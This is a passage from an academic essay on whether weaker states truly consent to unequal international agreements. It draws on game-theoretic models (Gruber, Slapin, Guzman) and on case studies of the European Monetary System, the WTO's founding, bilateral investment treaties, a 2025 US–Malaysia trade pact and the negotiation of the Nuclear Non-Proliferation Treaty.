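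In the same example, the losers do not leave later because withdrawing would bring them 4, since the arrangement worth 10 no longer exists. The founders may also try to prevent its return. *Rethinking the Rational Foundations of Supranational Governance* (Gruber 1999) uses the North American Free Trade Agreement to argue that founders design institutions to stop reluctant partners from undoing the new arrangement if they get the chance.

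### Italy, Britain and the European Monetary System

Gruber's main case is the European Monetary System, which France and Germany launched in 1979 to limit swings between European currencies. Its core was the exchange-rate mechanism, under which members kept their currencies close to agreed rates. Countries with high inflation had reason to be wary, because the negotiators left most of the work of correcting exchange rates to the country with the weaker currency. If the lira fell too far against the Deutschmark, Italy would have to spend its reserves or cut public spending, while Germany was only loosely expected to help. Aspinwall (2000), in *Creating Stability*, says that the British, French and Italian governments all knew that joining meant austerity.

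Gruber (1999), in *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power*, argues that Italy and Britain joined the European Monetary System only to avoid being left behind, because France and Germany stood to gain from it and could go ahead without them. Italy and Britain would have preferred to keep the floating exchange rates of the 1970s, but that was no longer possible once their neighbours had set up the new system.

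The dates are a problem for the British half of this account. Britain belonged to the system from the start but stayed out of the exchange-rate mechanism, the part that imposed the burdens, until 1990. British governments therefore preferred exclusion from the mechanism to membership for eleven years. Gruber's model can accommodate this if exclusion was worth 7 to Britain in 1979 and had fallen to 5 by 1990, with membership at 6 throughout. But one can adjust the numbers to fit any decision, so the decision alone is poor evidence for them.

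Aspinwall offers a different explanation. He finds that centrist parties favoured stable exchange rates while the far left and far right opposed them, and that British institutions gave the opponents more influence than French or Italian ones did. The prime minister, James Callaghan, first supported joining the mechanism but changed his mind to hold his minority government together. On this account, the political risk to Callaghan of joining influenced Britain's decision more than the harm to the country of being excluded.

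Italy fits the model better. It asked for larger transfers to Europe's poorer regions, did not get what it wanted, and joined anyway. But it may not have lost, because many Italian policymakers wanted lower inflation and found it useful to blame the necessary cuts on Europe. *Stabilization through integration* (2019) argues that this external constraint decisively helped the supporters of deflation inside Italy. Membership may have been worth 11 to them and 3 to a worker in a protected factory. A single figure for Italy hides how one group of Italians used the treaty to defeat another.

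In *Can the European Monetary System be Copied Outside Europe?*, Giavazzi and Giovannini found that the system had met considerable scepticism in 1978 but had become remarkably popular ten years later. The economist Halevi is less positive about how the benefits were shared, assigning the economic gains mainly to West Germany and the political gains mainly to France. Any assessment also depends on the period it covers, because currency speculation drove the pound and the lira out of the exchange rate mechanism in September 1992.

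Even if the two governments later gained, Gruber could still be right about why they joined, since a government can resent a choice and later be glad of it. Such gains would mean that a government's willingness or reluctance to sign is weak evidence of whether it will gain or lose in the long run. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insights into why states join institutions but rejects his explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

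### When the option of leaving weakens a state

Slapin (2007), in *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration*, shows that a reluctant state's option of leaving can help its partner rather than the reluctant state itself. He places two states on a line from 0 (no integration) to 1 (complete integration). Suppose the reluctant state wants 0.2, its partner wants 0.8, and they start at 0. Each state's loss is the distance between the outcome and what it wanted.

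If nobody can leave and each state has a veto, the partner can get no further than 0.4. That is as far from 0.2 as the starting point is, so the reluctant state ends up no worse off than before. If leaving is possible and the veto is no longer guaranteed, the partner can propose 0.8 and tell the other state to accept or go. Accepting means a loss of 0.6, three times the reluctant state's loss at the start, but it will accept if it would lose even more by leaving. If it would lose only 0.5 by leaving, it can credibly threaten to go, and the partner will back down if it would lose more than 0.4 from the departure. The option of leaving therefore helps a state only if the state would lose less by leaving than by accepting, and its partner would lose more from the departure than from backing down.

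Britain both made and received threats in its dealings with Europe. In 1974 Harold Wilson threatened to take Britain out of the European Community and obtained what he called significant concessions. In 1978, according to research that Slapin cites, France and Germany answered British demands by threatening to leave Britain out of the new monetary system. They threatened to exclude Britain again in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher resisted majority voting on the internal market. Thatcher had more success when she threatened to veto other business, which won her a two-thirds budget rebate.

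Slapin also objects that Gruber merges two kinds of harm. A state that joins may have to accept a policy it dislikes, while a state that stays out may suffer because investors and other governments think less of it. The distinction affects who is responsible for making exclusion so bad. If staying out is worth only 4 because the founders have closed their markets, they are responsible for the fall, but their share of the responsibility is harder to determine if the cause is bond traders' dislike of outsiders.

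### Investment treaties and competition between the weak

In Guzman's model, weaker states do most of the damage to one another. He was trying to explain why many poorer countries opposed the Hull Rule at the United Nations while signing bilateral investment treaties that gave foreign investors even more protection. Western governments had long maintained the rule, which said that a state that takes a foreigner's property must pay "prompt, adequate, and effective" compensation. It was named after the American secretary of state who formulated it in 1938. Poorer countries attacked it after decolonisation, and in 1973 the General Assembly passed a resolution against it by 108 votes to one. By July 1996 there were 1,010 bilateral investment treaties.

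The treaties solve a problem for a country that wants investment. In Guzman's example, a firm considers spending $60 million on a plant that will cost another $10 million to run and bring in $100 million. The host government promises it cheap power and water and no taxes. Once the plant is built, the government could withdraw the cheap utilities, which would cut revenue to $85 million, and then take 40 per cent of that in tax. The firm would be left with $51 million, which is $19 million less than it spent. It would still keep operating, because closing would lose it the whole $60 million. A firm that foresees this will not build, even if the government means to keep its word. A treaty that lets the firm take the government to binding arbitration makes the promise believable.

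A country that can make believable promises will draw investors away from countries that cannot. But if every country can make them, they bid against one another with tax breaks and looser regulations until the winner keeps little or none of the benefit. The following figures, for two similar host states, match Guzman's argument, though he gives no payoff table. State A's payoff comes first in each pair.

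| | B does not sign | B signs |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not sign** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A signs** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

Signing raises A's payoff from 10 to 12 if B stays out, and from 4 to 6 if B signs. A therefore does better by signing in either case, and so does B, so both sign and get 6 each when they could have had 10 each by staying out. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the investors, who may gain more than the two hosts lose. Guzman thinks the treaties make the world as a whole richer but probably make developing countries poorer. The duties formally bind both parties, but they usually constrain only the poorer one, because few of its firms invest in the richer one.

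The model also explains why the same governments took one position in the UN General Assembly and the opposite position in the treaties they signed. In the General Assembly they were setting a rule for all developing countries at once, so none of them could gain an advantage over the others by departing from the common position.

This argument assumes that investors move quickly from one poor country to another but are slow to give up on poor countries altogether. If worse terms everywhere would drive most of them back to rich countries, the hosts would lose more from missing investment than they saved by not competing. Guzman did not establish this assumption, but he finds it plausible because poor countries resemble one another in wages and natural resources. He adds that no other theory explains how poor countries behaved, but this argument is weaker because it uses their behaviour to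 support the assumption that is supposed to explain it.

Montt (2007), in *The BIT Generation's Emergence as a Collective Action Problem*, later denied that the hosts were in a prisoner's dilemma and attributed the spread of the treaties to network effects, which make something more useful to each user as others adopt it. The 12 in the table is also open to question, because Bauerle Danzman (2016) reports that investment treaties seem on the whole to do little to attract investment. If signing alone brings in hardly any investment, a government that signed may simply have misjudged what it would get.

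### A treaty that restrains the neighbours too

An unequal treaty can also leave its weaker members better off. Suppose five small neighbouring states could each build nuclear weapons within a few years. Each fears that the others will, and has begun spending money it cannot spare to prepare. This situation is worth 5 to each of them. A great power proposes a treaty under which the five give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, while the great power keeps its own. If all five join, each can stop preparing for its neighbours' bombs, and membership is worth 9 to each.

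A state might do best by staying out of the treaty while its neighbours disarm. Suppose this would be worth 11. If all five states reasoned this way, none would join and each would be back at 5. The treaty's supporters therefore agree to sell no reactor fuel to states that stay out, which reduces the value of staying out from 11 to 7. Each of the five now prefers to join.

Here too, other states have deliberately made refusal less attractive, but each small state ends up 4 better off than before the treaty. The great power has removed each small state's chance to benefit from its neighbours' restraint without accepting any itself. Someone who knew only that outsiders had lost their fuel supply might mistake this for a case of Gruber's go-it-alone power and wrongly conclude that the treaty had left its members worse off.

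### What a ratification reveals

All three stories end with a weaker state choosing to ratify, and in all three it gains exactly 2 by doing so.

| | Old status quo | Staying out | Joining | If all the weaker states refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going it alone | 10 | 4 | 6 | about 4 |
| Competing for investment | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Mutual restraint | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

Ratification shows that a state preferred joining a treaty to staying out, but not how it ranked either option against the old status quo, which no state could preserve by refusing on its own. Telling whether the state lost requires knowing how it ranked all three. A state that ranks the old status quo first, membership second and exclusion last is worse off because the treaty exists, even if it signed eagerly, while a state that ranks membership first has gained, even if its diplomats complained throughout.

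Gruber's model and Guzman's have the same ranking, and the first two rows differ only in the last column, which shows what the weaker states could achieve by acting together. If host states all refused investment treaties, they would get their 10 back, so a pact to refuse would benefit them if they could keep it. Outsiders would gain little from refusing together, because the founders can proceed without them. In the third case, a joint refusal would bring back the arms race.

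Whether a state loses by signing also depends on which earlier moment counts as the status quo. Guzman points out that developing countries would refuse a multilateral investment treaty if the alternative were no treaty, but might accept one after they had signed hundreds of bilateral treaties. Suppose a state got 10 before any of these treaties existed, gets 6 now, and would get 7 under the multilateral treaty. Signing gains it 1 compared with now but leaves it 3 worse off than before the treaties. A government that took office last year may not think that having no treaties was ever an option for it.

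Evidence about the ranking has to come from sources other than the ratification. A state's votes and proposals before the regime existed are useful, as are its internal papers, if historians can get them. Public statements are less reliable, because a government that wants better terms has reason to say it would be happy outside, and one defending the result to its parliament has reason to say it got what it wanted. Even when internal papers are accurate, they record what particular ministers thought. If Callaghan's view of the exchange-rate mechanism changed with his majority, there may have been no stable British ranking.

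### What payoffs leave out

Even a complete and accurate ranking would not show whether anyone had wronged the state. Refusing can leave a state just as badly off whether or not it was entitled to something better, as with the two fuel contracts. Italy and Britain had no obvious right to a floating franc and Deutschmark, so it is hard to say that France and Germany coerced them, even if Gruber is right about everything else. The founders would look more like Zimmerman's employer on the island if they had also pressed other countries not to trade with outsiders.

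It is even harder to identify a wrongdoer in Guzman's model. Each host state lowers the others' payoffs by competing for investors, which it is generally free to do. The richer states do choose to negotiate with the hosts one at a time, and on Guzman's account they would probably not have got the same terms from the hosts as a group. Whether negotiating separately wrongs the hosts depends, again, on what rich states owe poor ones.

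The three-way ranking also omits feasible treaties that nobody proposed, and Buchanan and Keohane would compare the actual treaty with those. In the restraint example, suppose a treaty that also disarmed the great power would have been worth 12 to each small state. All five could then prefer the unequal treaty to the arms race and still ask why they were offered only 9.

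## Case studies and statistics from trade and investment treaties

When the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1995, developing countries faced roughly the choice that Gruber modelled, between an unwelcome new regime and exclusion from it. GATT members took decisions by consensus, so any government could block a decision by objecting. Ghana formally had as much power as the United States, but the United States and the European Community (EC) still set most of the WTO's terms.

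### How two members got round everyone's veto

In *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, Steinberg (2009) explains that under the old system's most-favoured-nation rule, a tariff cut for one member applied to all. The large economies traded concessions with one another and cared little about small markets. Most developing countries could therefore keep their own tariffs high while benefiting from other countries' cuts. They could also stay out of optional agreements on matters such as subsidies.

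By the Uruguay Round (1986–94), American and European companies wanted worldwide rules on services, investment and intellectual property, which most developing countries opposed. The ministers who launched the round kept the talks on goods separate from those on services, and used the phrase "single undertaking" only for goods. India later put on record that the phrase created no legal link between the two sets of talks, and the EC did not object.

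In October 1990 the United States and the EC circulated informal papers that used the phrase very differently. Raghavan (1990), in *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform*, reported from Geneva that a state would now have to accept nearly all the agreements or none. Amending the GATT could not achieve this, because an amendment bound only the members that accepted it. The United States proposed a successor agreement instead. The EC thought it unwise to withdraw from the GATT yet, but wrote in its paper that the idea could be "used as a leverage" if too few states accepted the results.

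In 1991, according to Steinberg, American and European negotiators agreed on a plan that they called "the power play":

1. They would withdraw from the GATT of 1947, which would end their most-favoured-nation duties to the other members.
2. They would sign the GATT 1994, which was the same in substance but legally a new treaty.
3. They would give most-favoured-nation treatment under the new treaty only to states that accepted all the WTO's multilateral agreements.

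A country that refused the treaty would lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. Its veto could not prevent this, because other countries could leave without a consensus. Christiano notes that the United States and Europe together produced about half the world's output in 1994, which made their threat to leave credible.

Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) places this episode in a longer history. In law-based bargaining, states rely on the procedural rules, and the results are roughly symmetrical and leave nobody worse off. In power-based bargaining, they also use outside advantages such as the size of their markets, so some states may end up worse off. Steinberg found that governments had launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining. He argues that powerful states kept the consensus rule, a practice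 he calls "organized hypocrisy", partly because listening to objections let them learn, before drafting a text, how much other states would accept.

Steinberg had worked as a lawyer for the US Trade Representative (USTR), the office that negotiates American trade agreements, and the 1990 papers support his account of the plan. It is harder to know how many governments joined because of it. Some had other reasons, such as a promise to phase out quotas on their textiles. Many also feared Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose trade sanctions on countries whose practices the USTR judges unfair. Under the GATT, the losing government in a dispute could block the ruling, and the United States often threatened sanctions instead. WTO rulings would bind the United States too. A government already threatened with sanctions might have preferred the WTO to the GATT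 even if nobody had threatened to leave.

Buchanan and Keohane cite Steinberg's research in support of their doubts about poor countries' consent. The research is good evidence that those countries had poor alternatives, but it doesn't show that the United States and the EC coerced them. The GATT allowed members to withdraw, so the United States and the EC were in the position of the large state whose fuel contract had expired, and on Wertheimer's test they were bargaining hard rather than coercing anyone. A poor country might reply that it was entitled to keep the market access it had enjoyed for decades. But that claim would have to rest on what rich countries owe poor ones, because most poor countries had opened their own markets very little in return.

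### Who gained from the Uruguay Round

Developing countries accepted new obligations on patents, services and foreign investment, and tighter limits on restricting imports when they ran short of foreign currency. Steinberg, in a passage Christiano quotes, says that most of them had long opposed these rules and that they gained nothing significant from the revised rules on subsidies and anti-dumping. Rich countries made only weak promises to cut the farm subsidies that hurt poor countries' exports.

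Measuring the balance between what countries give and receive is difficult. In *Market access bargaining in the Uruguay Round*, Finger, Reincke and Castro used a unit called the percentage point dollar, a tariff cut of one percentage point on one dollar of trade. A country that cuts its tariff from 10 to 7 per cent on $2 million of imports has given 6 million of these units. They found that the balance varied widely. Steinberg, citing studies of this kind, reports that the United States received deeper cuts than it gave, while India, South Korea and Thailand gave much deeper cuts than they received.

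These figures measure the results by the standards of the negotiators, who count their own country's tariff cuts as a loss. Most economists think a country usually gains from cutting its tariffs, because its consumers and factories pay less for imports. India could therefore have had the worst balance of concessions and still have become richer as a result.

Economists have used models to estimate the gains from the Uruguay Round. In *Quantifying the Uruguay Round*, Harrison, Rutherford and Tarr (1997) modelled trade among twenty-four regions in twenty-two groups of goods. They estimated that the round would make the world $96 billion a year better off in the short run, and as much as $171 billion a year once investment had adjusted. In their model, some developing countries lost in the short run, but almost all gained in the long run. Other modellers generally agreed, and usually named the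 food-importing countries of sub-Saharan Africa as the exceptions, since lower farm subsidies in rich countries would make imported food more expensive. Steinberg adds that developed countries received a disproportionate share of the gains in several models.

These models compare the world after the round with the world as it would have been without it. They therefore help us judge whether membership was better for a state than the old status quo, which its ratification cannot show. If the long-run estimates are right, most developing countries preferred, or should have preferred, the WTO to the GATT. They would then differ from the losers in Gruber's model, even though the United States and the EC used the kind of power he describes.

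But the estimates mainly cover trade in goods, and patents and administrative costs could have cancelled a small gain. Finger and Philip Schuler estimated in 1999 that carrying out just some of the new agreements could cost many of the least developed countries a whole year's development budget. The models are also hard to check against what happened later, because so much else changed. Whalley, an economist who reviewed them, doubted that anyone could do it reliably.

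Governments had even less information at the time. None of the delegations that Finger and colleagues interviewed had tried to calculate the value of the concessions it received. Poor countries may have suffered more from a mistake about procedure. According to Raghavan, many of them had taken little part in the talks on the new subjects, and some of their diplomats said privately that they would not sign the results, which had been possible in earlier rounds. By the time they learned that they could not do this again, they had missed four years of negotiations.

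Developing countries did better in the next round, which began at Doha in 2001. In the Uruguay Round, a rich country could split a coalition by offering one member a better deal on a single issue. Steinberg explains that developing countries now took common positions on whole bundles of issues, so each member had something to lose by leaving. They blocked many American and European proposals this way, but could not get what they wanted. He also thought nobody could repeat the power play, because the United States and the EC had by then signed trade agreements with dozens of countries, and those countries would keep their access to the American and European markets even if the WTO collapsed.

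### Economic weakness and investment treaties

Thousands of bilateral investment treaties allow comparisons between weak states that faced different pressures, which the WTO's single founding does not. The United Nations counted 385 of these treaties at the end of the 1980s and 1,857 at the end of the 1990s.

Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons tested Guzman's idea that poor countries signed bilateral investment treaties to compete for investment. In *Competing for Capital* (2006), they followed pairs of countries from 1960 to 2000 and estimated what made a pair without a treaty more likely to sign one in a given year. They counted two host countries as competitors if, for example, they exported similar products or sold to the same markets. A host was more likely to sign if its competitors had already done so. Officials copying their neighbours could have produced much the same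 pattern, so the researchers also tested whether countries followed others with a similar culture, and found less support for that.

Hosts were also more likely to sign while they were using credit from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Elkins and colleagues took this as some evidence of coercion, since the IMF or its main shareholders might have demanded treaties in return for loans. But governments borrow from the IMF when they are short of foreign currency, which is also when they most want foreign investors, so the same correlation could appear without any such demands.

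Simmons returned to the subject in *Bargaining over BITs, Arbitrating Awards* (2014) and examined the treaties' terms as well as their number. She found that developing countries tended to make these treaties when their economies were doing badly, and that they accepted stricter arbitration at those times.

Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt compared explanations for such differences in *Evaluating Three Explanations for the Design of Bilateral Investment Treaties* (2014). They measured enforcement by coding whether each treaty committed the host to arbitration in advance, whether an established institution would run it, and how many kinds of arbitration an investor could choose from. Enforcement was stronger when the capital-exporting country had more bargaining power, and when it had large multinational companies or a right-wing government. They found no evidence that hosts with the worst reputations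 or the weakest institutions had the strictest treaties, as they would if governments with poor reputations chose strict terms to reassure investors.

These findings make it hard to argue that the terms simply reflect what host countries wanted, but they do not show that anyone coerced a host. A country in recession may accept strict arbitration because a new factory is worth more to it than it would be in a boom. It would accept the same terms whether the other government had threatened to cut off its aid or had only sent it a standard draft, and the two cases would look the same in a study that records only growth rates and treaty clauses. Evidence of a threat would have to come from letters, minutes or interviews, and someone would still have to decide whether the host had a right to what it was threatened with losing.

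The studies also cover treaties that governments signed, or pairs of countries that might have signed one, so they contain little about drafts that weak states rejected. If many poor countries refused strict terms without harm, those that accepted had a better alternative to signing than their weakness suggests.

### Officials who did not know what they had signed

Lauge Poulsen interviewed officials from many developing countries for *Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy* (2015) and found that many governments had not understood their treaties. Some officials thought of the treaties as gestures of friendship, suitable for signing during a president's visit, and did not realise that a foreign company could use one to sue their government. Bargaining models and statistical studies usually assume that governments understood what they signed.

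Pakistan is the best-known example. In 2001 a Swiss company brought a claim under a treaty that Pakistan had signed in 1995. According to Poulsen, the government could find no record of the negotiations, or even its own copy of the treaty, and had to ask Switzerland for one. In 2019 a tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay a mining company about $5.8 billion under another treaty, with Australia. That was nearly as much as the IMF had agreed to lend the country that month.

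In a 2009 review, South Africa's government concluded that its leaders had not been fully told about the possible consequences of the country's investment treaties. By then, European investors were using two of the treaties to challenge its policy of increasing black ownership of mines.

An official who signed a treaty that later proved expensive has a reason to tell interviewers that nobody understood it. But statistical evidence from Poulsen and Emma Aisbett fits the interviews. In *When the Claim Hits* (2013), they showed that developing countries typically became more cautious about signing treaties only after an investor had brought a claim against them, though news of claims against other countries was available earlier. A government that had understood the risk and accepted it as the price of investment would have had less reason to become more cautious after its first claim.

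Van Rooyen's charge of irresponsibility seems fair to a ministry that lost its own treaty, but less fair to taxpayers who must pay an award twenty years later. Ignorance and pressure also count against different premises of the argument from consent. A minister who signs a treaty as a gesture of friendship may act voluntarily, but it is doubtful that he has agreed to the unequal terms at all.

Several governments have since tried to leave their investment treaties. South Africa began ending its treaties with European countries in 2012. Starting in 2016, India sent termination notices to 58 countries and proposed a new model treaty, under which an investor would usually have to spend five years in Indian courts before going to arbitration. Indonesia let many of its treaties expire and renegotiated some of them, and Ecuador ended its remaining treaties in 2017. In 2020, twenty-three members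 of the European Union agreed to end the investment treaties among themselves. Many of these dated from the 1990s, when the poorer countries of central and eastern Europe were looking for western capital.

Investment treaties are easier to leave than the NPT, but leaving takes effect slowly. A government that learns what it agreed to only when it is first sued can refuse protection to new investors fairly soon. Most treaties, though, protect existing investments for another ten to twenty years after the treaty ends.

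### Malaysia's agreement with the United States

When Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025, its government knew what it was signing and what would happen if it refused. That April, President Trump had announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world's countries, including 24 per cent on Malaysian goods. By August, after negotiations, the rate was 19 per cent. The two governments signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 26 October, during Trump's visit to Kuala Lumpur.

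The terms were far from reciprocal. The text published by the American Presidency Project sets out tariffs for both countries, but its article on import quotas binds only Malaysia. If the United States restricts imports from a third country for economic or national security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt an equivalent measure or agree a timetable for doing so. If Malaysia makes a trade agreement that jeopardises essential American interests, the United States may end the pact and restore the tariff of April 2025. Malaysia has no matching powers. According to *The US–Malaysia Agreement*, a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, Malaysia would also cut duties on American goods and encourage purchases from and investment in the United States. In return, the United States would keep its general rate at 19 per cent and was expected to lower it to zero for certain products.

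Opposition politicians said the government had signed away Malaysia's independence. The trade minister at the time, Zafrul Aziz, replied that Malaysia would have to follow American restrictions only where it shared the concern behind them. The article mentions a shared concern but does not specify who decides whether there is one.

The threat behind this agreement differed from the one in 1991, when the United States and the EC threatened to leave a treaty, as they were entitled to do. In 2025 the United States was still a member of the WTO, where it had promised other members not to raise its tariffs above fixed limits, most of them far below 19 per cent. Unless, as Washington maintained, a national security exception applied, it was threatening to break its promise to Malaysia. This is like the fuel contract with six years left to run, and it probably meets Wertheimer's first test for coercion,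 though that would not make the agreement legally void.

His second test is whether Malaysia had a reasonable alternative to signing. Later events suggest that its alternative was better than its ministers could have known. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the law Trump had used for the reciprocal tariffs did not authorise them. A temporary global tariff of 10 per cent replaced them. When it expired on 24 July, the United States used Section 301 to impose tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on sixty economies, citing forced labour, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026). Malaysia's rate was 10 per cent, about half of what it had accepted in the agreement. Yusof (2026) explains in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* that even this rate depended on promised labour reforms.

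Malaysia had still not ratified the agreement. In July the new trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that the government would assess it and consult members of parliament before deciding, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Even without ratification, trade with the United States rose by 39.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises despite additional tariffs, says Johari* (2026). That figure includes imports, and demand for computer chips may explain much of the growth. A furniture exporter could have lost most of its American customers with little effect on the total.

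On 25 November 2026 the USTR proposed further tariffs under Section 301, this time over excess industrial capacity. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026) reports that the proposals covered fourteen economies, at rates from 15 to 35 per cent. Malaysia faced up to 18 per cent on top of the existing 10, for a total of 28 per cent, according to The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026). Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) explains that the additional rate could rise to 25 per cent if the USTR was dissatisfied with the talks or with Malaysia's commitments under the agreement. The USTR expects to set the final rate in the first quarter of 2027.

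Johari answered that the total must not exceed the 19 per cent in the agreement, and that Malaysia should "retain the benefit of being among the first nations to sign". Both governments were therefore relying on an agreement that Malaysia had not ratified as of the last report in July. By delaying ratification, Malaysia had kept its legal freedom to refuse, but the USTR could still punish it for failing to do what the agreement required.

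Johari's remark also fits Guzman's model of competition between weaker states. Cambodia signed a similar agreement on the same day as Malaysia. Thailand's prime minister and President Trump confirmed another on 17 November 2026, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement* (2026). Each of these countries sells to American buyers who could order from its neighbours instead, so each has reason to want a lower tariff than the others, even if it dislikes the terms.

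South Korea was also among the fourteen economies (The News International, *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?*, 2026), although it has had a free-trade agreement with the United States since 2012. Steinberg had expected such agreements to protect smaller countries from another power play, but they can do so only if the United States keeps them or a court can enforce them. A country that challenged the new tariffs at the WTO might win, but the United States could then appeal to a body that has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019 because Washington has blocked new appointments.

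## The historical record of how states came to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is old enough that many American records about it are now open, as are the transcripts of the Geneva conference where governments argued over its wording. Historians will probably wait decades to read what Malaysia's ministers said to one another before they signed in 2025. The NPT records show that governments joined for very different reasons, and that some of the loudest objectors had the most influence on the text.

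### The negotiations in Geneva

Ireland began proposing limits on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, and in 1961 the General Assembly called for a treaty. That year the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which met in Geneva from 1962. Five of its members belonged to NATO, five to the Warsaw Pact and eight to neither: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France never took its seat. The American and Soviet delegates co-chaired the committee and negotiated with each other in private, so the other members often saw a text only after the two had agreed on it.

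West Germany was the main obstacle to the treaty for several years. The United States was considering a Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, and the Soviet Union would accept no treaty that let West Germans share control of nuclear weapons. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made both governments more eager for an agreement. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents, describes fears that India and Japan would follow China, and dates the decline of the Multilateral Force to the summer of 1965.

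The United States presented a draft treaty that August. Using the conference transcripts, Hamidi (2019), in *Law as discursive resource*, found that the draft resembled the final NPT but contained no commitment to disarm. The chief American delegate, William Foster, said his government was ready to agree on disarmament measures, but that neither those measures nor the treaty should wait for the other. Countries without nuclear weapons would therefore have given up the right to build them in return for a separate offer to keep negotiating on disarmament. A Soviet draft in September was stricter about sharing nuclear weapons within alliances but required non-nuclear states to give up the same right. In November the General Assembly resolved that the treaty should be a step towards nuclear disarmament and should balance the responsibilities of nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

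Washington also had its own reasons to hurry. In 1966, Foster advised the Secretary of State that, because of the war in Vietnam, the United States "badly needs" to show that it is serious about curbing the arms race. An essay in New Left Review that is highly critical of the treaty quotes this advice.

On 24 August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts, which had no agreed text on safeguards, no article on disarmament and no end date. India and Brazil argued that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons should stop everyone from making them. In a letter quoted in Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the French embassy in Washington complained that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries". West Germany, which belonged to neither the committee nor the United Nations, lobbied the Americans directly. Over the next ten months the objectors won several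 changes.

| What non-nuclear states asked for | What they got |
|---|---|
| Disarmament by the nuclear powers, with a timetable | Article VI, a duty to negotiate in good faith, with no timetable |
| Help with peaceful nuclear energy | Article IV, a right to peaceful uses and a promise of cooperation |
| The right to set off peaceful nuclear explosions | Article V, a share in the benefits of explosions carried out by the nuclear powers |
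| A limited term | Twenty-five years, after which a majority would decide on extension |
| Guarantees against nuclear attack | Nothing in the treaty, but a Security Council resolution welcoming promises of help |
| Inspections for everyone | Compulsory inspections for non-nuclear states only, with voluntary ones for some civilian plants elsewhere |

The third row reflects the hope of engineers in the 1960s that nuclear explosives could be used to dig canals and harbours. Ethiopia's delegate objected that a poor country needed to keep every route to development open. The superpowers replied that a device for digging a harbour would also destroy a city, and they did not give way.

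Mexico had proposed that the nuclear powers negotiate in good faith towards specific disarmament measures, including an end to nuclear tests and the elimination of their stockpiles. The final article kept the phrase about good faith, dropped the list of measures and extended the duty to negotiate to all parties. India had pressed for a timetable but, according to Hamidi, eventually settled for a vague commitment. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whom the National Security Archive quotes, finds it "amazing that anyone ever took it seriously".

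New Left Review treats the new articles as concessions that the superpowers added hurriedly to placate opponents. Hamidi gives the non-nuclear states more credit. Polish and Swedish delegates spoke of a "non-nuclear club", and Brazil and Sweden called themselves "non-nuclear powers", as though not having the bomb gave them status. She argues that by building an identity around the category, these governments helped to entrench the division they complained about. Both accounts have some merit. The non-nuclear states got their way mostly on points that required little of the superpowers at the time, such as a promise of cooperation that specified no amounts. The treaty's limited term was more valuable because it guaranteed them another chance to bargain in 1995.

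Governments also differed in what they knew about the text. American nuclear weapons were stationed in West Germany for West German forces to use in a war, and the West German government wanted to know whether this could continue. In January 1967 Foster assured the West German ambassador that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. American officials showed their interpretation to the Soviet government but did not publish it until July 1968, when the Senate took up the treaty. By then more than fifty states had signed. A non-aligned government that had read Article I as forbidding such arrangements could fairly say that it had not agreed to them by signing, though it was still free not to ratify.

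On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. How a state voted was a poor predictor of whether it would join. Israel voted in favour but has never joined, while Tanzania and Zambia voted against and are now parties.

### Neighbours, reactors and little to give up

Tanzania and Zambia, which joined in May 1991, are a good example of states whose decision depended on a neighbour's weapons. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs. In 1990, as it was giving them up, it offered to join the treaty if the other states in the region did the same, and it acceded in July 1991. New Left Review counts six sub-Saharan states that had held out while South Africa had the bomb. This case is close to the example of mutual restraint among five small neighbours. However, the link is inferred from the order of events, and the Cold War was ending at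 the same time. Cabinet papers from Lusaka or Dar es Salaam might show that aid donors mattered as much as South Africa did.

Many other governments were attracted by nuclear power. New Left Review attributes this motive to a group of authoritarian governments, including those of Iran, Mexico and the Philippines. The Philippines ratified in 1972, and within a few years Ferdinand Marcos's government had ordered an American reactor. It was finished in the 1980s but has never run. Most countries that had hoped for reactors did not get even that far. In 1978 the United States decided to export nuclear fuel only to countries that accepted further safeguards, so states that had joined for the technology faced new terms after they had already committed.

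In the treaty's early years, states outside it could buy reactors too, so the fear of losing access to them did not drive these states to join. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, which had refused to sign, several reactors and the plants to enrich and reprocess its own fuel. Few members were ever offered as much. In an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987), the political scientist Joseph Nye, who ran non-proliferation policy under President Carter, recalled American efforts in those years to stop such exports to Brazil and Pakistan. If outsiders could get deals like Brazil's, a member that had joined to get reactors had a reasonable alternative when it signed. It may have a complaint about a broken promise, but it can hardly say it was forced to join.

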